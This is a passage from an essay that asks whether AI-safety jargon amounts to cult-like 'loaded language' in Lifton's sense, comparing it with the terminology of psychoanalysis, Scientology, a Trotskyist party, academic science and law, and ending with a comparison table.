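She was less careful on social media, where she wrote that people put present threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, calls the phrase "totally inappropriate" but accepts her finding. It argues that any bias she had would have been against the people her result helped. The phrase is emotively loaded, but in this case it did not stop an opponent from weighing the evidence.

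Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while existing systems urgently need governing. Their paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, is a September 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. They accept that long-term risks are real but object to how longtermists weigh them. A longtermist who multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people gets a figure that no present injustice can match. Loi and colleagues conclude that longtermists and people focused on present harms can't negotiate over priorities, because this method will always put extinction first.

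That describes some longtermists, but as Brennan replied to Torres, people can fear AI without being longtermists. Loi and colleagues also give examples of influence. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research and had paid for a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

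These examples show that people worried about extinction have money and access, but not whether work on present harms lost funding or attention as a result. The paper does not compare the $336 million with spending on present harms, or indicate whether the donors would otherwise have paid for audits of biased software. The Senate's forums on AI included sessions on jobs, elections and privacy as well as on catastrophic risk.

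Hoes and Gilardi's result can't settle this dispute because they measured survey ratings, not attention in policy. A person can raise their ratings for both bias and extinction, since one doesn't limit the other. But legislatures have limited time and funders have limited budgets, so what they give to one cause may come out of another, even if every voter cares about both.

But the total attention paid to AI can also grow. Suppose a parliament holds four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. Warnings of extinction then make AI a bigger issue, and the parliament holds twelve, four of them about extinction. The share of hearings about present harms falls to two-thirds, but their number doubles to eight. Whether the warnings distracted from present harms therefore depends on whether one measures the share of hearings or the number.

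Someone would also have to show what caused the change. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds to the claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment with a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people humanise AI, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle the effects on agendas, funding and regulation. Records of hearings and grants from before and after 2023 would be better evidence of those effects than another survey.

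### Strangers and members

In all these experiments, people encountered the wording briefly and on their own. Bullock's survey took about twenty minutes, and nobody in it would lose a friend or a job by calling the jargon nonsense. Lifton's students, by contrast, lived for months among people who could punish them for using the wrong words. A brief experiment can show that a word affects a stranger's feelings or judgment, but not how it affects someone who has used it for years among colleagues whose approval matters.

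The comparison between novices and experts gives weak evidence against the charge. The neuroscientists in Weisberg's study had used the vocabulary of the brain for years and were less impressed by it than beginners were. Väth's online study points the same way. Long use of a technical language may teach people to notice when someone is using it to say nothing. But neuroscientists can check many of their claims in a laboratory, while people who forecast the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet get far less correction. People who see through jargon may also be more likely to become experts in the first place.

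An experimenter could try the same thing with AI safety. Members of LessWrong and outsiders with a similar education would read circular explanations, some in plain English and some in the forum's own terms, and write down their questions. If members asked more questions about the jargon versions than the outsiders did, they would resemble the neuroscientists. If they asked fewer, and fewer still when the explanation appeared under Yudkowsky's name, the result would be much closer to what Lifton described.

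## How the jargon of other fields compares

Lifton conceded that every group loads its language to some degree, so a few loaded terms don't distinguish AI safety from other groups. Supporting the charge requires a comparison with other fields. Nobody seems to have measured how often terms are used to end arguments across fields, but researchers have studied the language of therapists, scientists, lawyers and sects separately. Their work gives some idea of how much loading is ordinary.

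### Psychoanalysis and "resistance"

Lifton compared thought reform with his own profession. He had studied at the psychoanalytic institute in Boston, and he told Deb Kory, in *Robert J. Lifton on Political Violence, Activism and Life as a Psycho-Historian*, that the same people were in a sense a trainee's therapists, teachers and judges, since the trainee was also a candidate for membership. A trainee with doubts about Freud had to confide them to people who were treating his neuroses and would decide on his career.

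In his book on thought reform, Lifton asked whether psychoanalytic institutes sometimes overused their favourite technical terms, and so tended "to load the language or to suggest a sacred science". He gave no example of a term that had this effect on a trainee, and he thought the training never came near thought reform. In 1937 Franz Alexander, then president of the American Psychoanalytic Association, had already urged that psychoanalysis stop being a "movement". Other analysts later proposed that a single institute should not control both a trainee's therapy and his teaching.

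Lifton told Kory that Freud was almost deified at the institute, and that he could use Freud's ideas about death creatively only after he left. The institute did not expel him, and psychoanalysts kept inviting him to speak. But he left for a chair at Yale, and a trainee who needed the institute's approval to earn a living would have had more to lose.

"Resistance" is the psychoanalytic term most like "bourgeois mentality". It means a patient's opposition to the treatment, especially a reluctance to become aware of unconscious ideas. Suppose an analyst tells a man that he resents his brother, and the man says he doesn't. The analyst can treat the denial as resistance, and so as evidence that the interpretation was right, even though agreement would have been evidence for it too.

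In "Constructions in Analysis" (1937), Freud discussed the accusation that analysts play "Heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients. He answered that neither a yes nor a no from the patient settles whether an interpretation is correct, and that the analyst should wait to see what the patient goes on to say and remember. This is a better rule than treating every denial as confirmation, but the analyst still decides which later remarks confirm the interpretation.

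The Chinese reformers also spoke of "resistance", meaning anything that stood in the way of reform. After studying them, Lifton became more careful with the word. He thought a therapist should ask whether the patient was opposing a cure or only the therapist's idea of one. The two might also have misunderstood each other or have different values. A therapist who asks this can keep using the word and still find out that the patient was right.

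Another term in the same vocabulary, "transference", can weaken the therapist's authority. It means a patient's tendency to treat the therapist as he once treated his parents. If the patient comes to believe that the therapist knows everything, the concept gives both of them a reason to question that belief. Lifton considered this an important check against totalism, though he warned that a therapist who explains everything by transference may encourage the patient to keep feeling like a child.

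AI safety has no standard term that treats disagreement as a symptom. The nearest example in the testimony is "defensive", as people around CFAR used it. They too worked on each other's minds, and Lifton worried about the institutes because of a similar mixture of therapy and employment.

### Scientology and a Trotskyist party

Two dictionaries of Scientology's vocabulary reportedly define more than 3,000 terms in over 1,100 pages. L. Ron Hubbard, the church's founder, invented some words, such as "thetan" for a spiritual being, and gave new meanings to familiar ones, including "communication", "ethics" and "control". An outsider who hears the familiar words may misunderstand them without realizing it. Lawyers have sometimes needed a former member to explain the church's records to a jury.

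Hubbard taught that people give up a subject or become confused only because they have gone past a word they didn't understand. If a student thinks one of Hubbard's claims is false, a supervisor can treat the objection as confusion and send him to the dictionary. If he looks up every word and still disagrees, the teaching implies that he missed one. Scientology therefore defines its terms more thoroughly than most professions do, but this does little to keep them open to argument, because a student must be able to understand a claim and still reject it.

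Critics of the church also cite Hubbard's rule that anyone who criticises Scientology has hidden crimes. The church can declare an opponent a "suppressive person", and members may then "disconnect" from him. The church describes disconnection as a member's free choice, while many former members say they lost their families through it. Either way, a Scientologist who rejects the vocabulary risks losing contact with other members, which is more serious than looking foolish in front of colleagues.

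The Committee for a Workers' International, a small Trotskyist organisation, had much less power over its members. In 1998 an analyst applied Lifton's eight themes to its documents and found constant promises of "dazzling" prospects and "colossal" opportunities in "the coming period". This is weak evidence by itself, since many companies' annual reports make similar promises and the analyst made no comparison with other documents.

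The party's quarrels are better evidence. When it split in 1991 and 1992, each side accused the other of "bending to the pressures of capitalism". A member who thought the leaders had misjudged an election could be told that his opinion came from a hostile class, and then nobody had to discuss the election. Both sides used the phrase, so no single leader had to enforce it.

The analyst also noticed that the party had been predicting much the same upheaval for decades. In 1996 the faction that had lost the split still expected convulsions in "the coming period" and thought that one victory in an important country could transform the world. Such predictions cannot be refuted, because "the coming period" has no end date. People in AI safety more often give years and probabilities, which others can check. However, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe this decade at 20 per cent loses little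 credibility if none occurs, so giving numbers only partly solves the problem.

### Scientists and their terms

Fontaneto, Martínez and colleagues write in *The use of the term ‘limnology’ and its scientometrics consequences for limnologists* that jargon lets scientists name new concepts and removes ambiguity, but may also shut out a broader audience. Many people who would like to read about lakes don't know the word "limnology", which means the study of lakes and other inland waters.

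Fields differ a good deal in how many technical terms they use. *Understanding disciplinary vocabularies using a full-text enabled domain-independent term extraction approach* compares twelve disciplines by dividing the number of different technical terms in their papers by the number of papers. Engineering came first with 35.70, and computer and information sciences came last with 8.05. The measure favours small collections, because later papers repeat many of the terms in earlier ones, and engineering had only 2,866 papers while computer science had 8,356. But collection size doesn't explain all of the variation, since ecology had 15.43 terms per paper and the social sciences had 8.96, with about 7,600 papers each.

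Much technical AI safety research belongs to computer science, which has rather little jargon by this measure. Nobody seems to have made the same count for LessWrong. Even if its posts contained more terms than an engineering paper, that would not show that the terms ended more arguments, since engineers presumably often argue about their 35.70 terms.

*Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers* (Martínez and Mammola, 2021) examines 21,486 articles about caves, which are studied by geologists, zoologists and anthropologists, each with their own terms. The more jargon an article had in its title and abstract, the fewer citations it received. According to Firstpost, the study used a list of about 1,500 terms, and no article with more than 450 citations had any of them in its title.

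The jargon may not have caused the difference. An article about the mouthparts of one cave beetle needs technical words and will interest few people, however good the writing. Very highly cited articles are also rare, so the absence of jargon from their titles could be partly due to chance. But if jargon does put off other scientists, a field can lose both newcomers and critics from neighbouring disciplines.

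Plain writing doesn't always bring more citations. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tests common advice about abstracts and reports that following half of it, including the usual tips on brevity and clarity, was associated with fewer citations. One possible reason is that longer abstracts contain more words for a search engine to find. Citations are a poor measure of whether readers understood a paper, and an even worse one of whether anyone challenged it.

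Barnett and Doubleday (2020) counted acronyms in more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts from 1950 to 2019 and found about 1.1 million different ones. Acronyms in abstracts grew from 0.4 per hundred words in 1956 to 4.1 in 2019, but 79 per cent of them appeared fewer than ten times in the whole collection. Rare acronyms make papers harder to read, but a term has to be repeated often to become a thought-terminating cliché. That could happen to "alignment" and "p(doom)", which people in AI safety use every day.

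Scientists also have at least one word that can end a discussion. Lifton quotes the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought that "It is unscientific!" had become the modern equivalent of "It is contrary to religion!" A referee who calls an experiment "unscientific" may explain that it had no control group, and the experimenter can answer that criticism. If the referee gives no reason, the experimenter learns only that the referee disapproves.

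### Why lawyers write as they do

Legal prose is notoriously hard to read, and people often blame its specialised concepts. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) tests this explanation. It compares contracts with film scripts, newspaper articles, academic papers and other writing, about 10 million words in all. Contracts made up some 3.5 million of those words, according to MIT News.

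The contracts had many more rare words, passive verbs and cases of unusual capitalization. They also had more centre-embedded clauses, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "the rent that the tenant who signed the lease owes is late". In an experiment with 108 people, even experienced readers remembered and understood less of a passage when it had these features. Centre-embedding reduced recall more than the other features, including the jargon.

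A reader who gives up on a contract may therefore blame the jargon when the problem is the sentence structure. The same could be true of someone who gives up on a long post about decision theory. Replacing "inferential gap" with plain words would not help much if the sentence around it had three nested clauses, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI safety writing.

Lawyers don't like legalese either. In a later study, lawyers judged simplified contracts to be as enforceable as the usual kind, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences quotes the study's senior author, Edward Gibson, as saying that they "overwhelmingly always wanted plain English". Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* attributes the style mostly to convenience and tradition, because lawyers save time and avoid risk by copying old contracts. The same explanation may fit a lot of jargon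 that critics attribute to a wish to control people. For example, a researcher may write "alignment" simply because earlier papers used the word.

Another experiment suggests that people also use legalese to sound authoritative. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even laypeople use legalese*, asked 286 people without legal careers to write either official laws or unofficial texts with equally complicated content. Participants used more convoluted language in the laws, whether they wrote them in one go or added to them step by step. The researchers call this explanation the "magic spell" hypothesis, because a spell also has to sound unlike ordinary speech.

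Legal jargon is closer to Lifton's concern, since readers may defer to words because they sound official. It may frighten a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, but it doesn't stop lawyers from arguing over what a clause means. In court, opposing lawyers are paid to argue for opposite readings, and the judge has to give reasons for choosing between them.

Lawyers even have a term meant to stop inquiry. A company can withhold a letter from its opponent by claiming the letter is "privileged", usually because it contains confidential legal advice. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the company must describe the letter well enough for the opponent to assess the claim. If the opponent still objects, a judge can read the letter in private and decide.

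Someone who withholds information as an "infohazard" asks listeners for similar trust, but AI safety seems to have no common rule for describing what was withheld, and no judge to check the claim. An organisation could list the subjects of its secret work, as lawyers do for documents they withhold. Letting an outsider read a sample would be hard to arrange when the secret is really dangerous, but courts manage it with some classified documents.

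### Jargon and status

Brown, Anicich and Galinsky (2020) compared the titles of about 64,000 dissertations and found that students at lower-status universities used more jargon. This could be because those universities teach different subjects, but Brown and colleagues also ran experiments in which people made to feel that they ranked below their rivals or audience chose more jargon. These people seemed to worry more about how others would judge them than about being clear.

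Lifton describes people with power imposing approved words on people without it, but nobody imposed any words in these experiments. A student who fills her first post with "p(doom)", "timelines" and "inferential gaps" may be nervous rather than indoctrinated, and she may drop the habit once she has a job. She could also be both nervous and indoctrinated. If employers are more impressed by someone who talks as they do, she has good reason to be nervous and a motive not to ask what the words mean.

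### What usually keeps a profession's words open

Professionals rarely have to consider whether their jargon has closed their minds, because several ordinary arrangements help them notice if it has.

A student can use a textbook to check a teacher's use of a word against a source the teacher didn't write. AI safety now has textbooks, including Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), but the field still has competing definitions of "alignment". A newcomer who looks up the word in several places may be confused, but she will learn that no single person controls its meaning, which a student of Scientology's dictionaries would not learn from them.

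Rival schools have a reason to find fault with each other's terms, and AI safety has plenty of rivalry, over both the size of the risk and the field's own terms. But rivals can still share a premise, as the two Trotskyist factions did in expecting the revolution. Disagreement does most good when it includes people who reject the shared premise, such as Barnett and his colleagues. People in the field answer such critics, but the study by Ahmed and her colleagues suggests that a newcomer can enter the field without encountering these critics.

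Outside review is another safeguard, but only part of AI safety's work gets it. Papers submitted to the main machine learning conferences go to referees who may never have read LessWrong, while posts on the forum get comments and votes mostly from other members. Referees can still miss a misleading word. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", by Turner and others, passed review at one of these conferences, NeurIPS, in 2021, and three years later Turner included "power-seeking" in his list of suspect terms.

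The ability to leave may matter more than any of these. Lifton imagines a graduate department whose head accepts only one doctrine and calls rival doctrines "unscientific". Students read those doctrines only to ridicule them, feel guilty if they start to agree, and depend on the head for their careers. He thought this was as close as education comes to totalism. It still differed from thought reform, because the students could eventually make a life outside the doctrine.

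How hard it is to leave AI safety varies widely from person to person. An engineer with skills that other companies want can leave easily, while someone who shares a house in Berkeley with colleagues, and whose friends and funding come from the same movement, has much more to lose. Defenders on LessWrong say that people who leave keep their friends, but nobody seems to have counted how many do, or compared them with people who leave a doctoral programme, a church or the army.

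### Whether academia is a cult too

Almost any demanding institution counts as a cult under a loose enough test. One LessWrong member argued that academia, Catholic monasteries and the army are obviously cults, and that nobody should trust an expert on cults who denies it. Asked to be more specific, the member described a graduate programme in the humanities, where students move to a new city every few years, mix mainly with other academics, and may go into debt. They think they have a higher calling, often become depressed, depend on an adviser who can ruin their careers, and can seem like failures if they quit.

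People who had been in academia disputed nearly all of this. A scientist with a British doctorate said students got paid, made friends wherever they liked, and often left for other work with everyone's good wishes. Someone from the social sciences said advisers were more likely to encourage a doubtful student to quit than to stay. Another member pointed out that universities have far more applicants than jobs and so make little effort to keep anyone, while cults work hard to stop people leaving. A commenter who had spent 23 years in academia thought it lacked the isolation and sleep deprivation that real cults use.

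One member objected more generally that calling academia a cult makes it harder to talk about actual cults. If the word covers both a lonely doctoral student and a follower of Jim Jones, who led more than 900 people to their deaths at Jonestown, it is little use as a warning. The same objection applies to calling AI safety a cult because its members use odd words and have a sense of mission, since doctoral students do too.

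Some of the points made in defence of academia don't apply to AI safety. Universities seldom recruit people by telling them that the world needs them, and many academics are cynical about their shared mission. AI safety organisations do recruit this way, through careers advice and fellowships, and many of their members sincerely believe in the mission. Armies and nursing schools do much the same, so this isn't proof of anything sinister, but it does make AI safety more like a cause than a university department.

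The discussion also contained some evidence about deference. Several members called Yudkowsky arrogant, and one called him a narcissist, while others defended him. According to Lifton, it was hard for people at his institute to say that Freud had been wrong. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because criticizing someone from behind a username is less risky than criticizing one's own analyst.

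The linguist Amanda Montell treats this kind of language as a spectrum, which agrees with Lifton's view that loading is a matter of degree. In *Cultish* (2021), she describes the special terms, redefined words and slogans that set members of a group apart. Her examples run from Jonestown and Scientology to sales schemes such as Amway and exercise classes such as SoulCycle. She doesn't think such language is always bad, but she wants people to recognise it.

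Montell's approach is better for noticing similarities than for judging them. Jennifer Wilson, who reviewed the book for *The New Republic*, thought most readers would be convinced they had once been in a cult. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader of Montell drew a more useful lesson, that jargon, rituals and slogans are mostly harmless, while punishing doubt and cutting members off from outsiders do serious damage. By that standard, a SoulCycle instructor who uses many slogans is less worrying than an office where nobody dares to question the director.

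The table applies the four questions to five fields. The answers are about particular terms or practices, since no field uses all its words in the same way. "Unknown" means that nobody seems to have gathered evidence on that point.

| Field | Can a speaker restate the term? | Can a speaker deny its claim? | Does inquiry continue? | Does it judge more than describe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychoanalysis ("resistance") | Yes. Lifton restates it as whatever stands in the way of a cure | With difficulty. Freud held that a patient's "no" settles nothing | Partly. Lifton told Kory about limits on criticising Freud, but analysts kept inviting him | Often. Lifton saw that it can assume the therapist is right |
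| Scientology | Only in the sense that Hubbard's dictionaries give | At a high price. Hubbard's rule treats criticism as a sign of hidden crimes | Hubbard's rule about misunderstood words sends the student back to the dictionary | "Suppressive person" does, in Hubbard's usage. Unknown for most terms |
| Law | Yes. Lawyers found plain contracts just as enforceable, as MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports | Yes. The federal rules let an opponent contest a claim of privilege | Yes. Under the same rules, a judge can inspect the document | Unknown. Martínez and colleagues measured difficulty, not judgment |
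| Academic science | Usually. Bullock and colleagues put ten terms per paragraph into plain words | Unknown in general. Not in the department that Lifton imagined | Unknown. Martínez and Mammola counted citations, not arguments | "Unscientific" can, as Polanyi noticed. Unknown for most terms |
| AI safety | Yes, but with several results. Christiano alone has used "alignment" in two senses | Usually. Taylor's account of "infohazard" is the main exception | It did in the LessWrong debate about "p(doom)". The general rate is unknown | "Infohazard" partly does, as Taylor argued. Christiano's narrow "alignment" hardly does |
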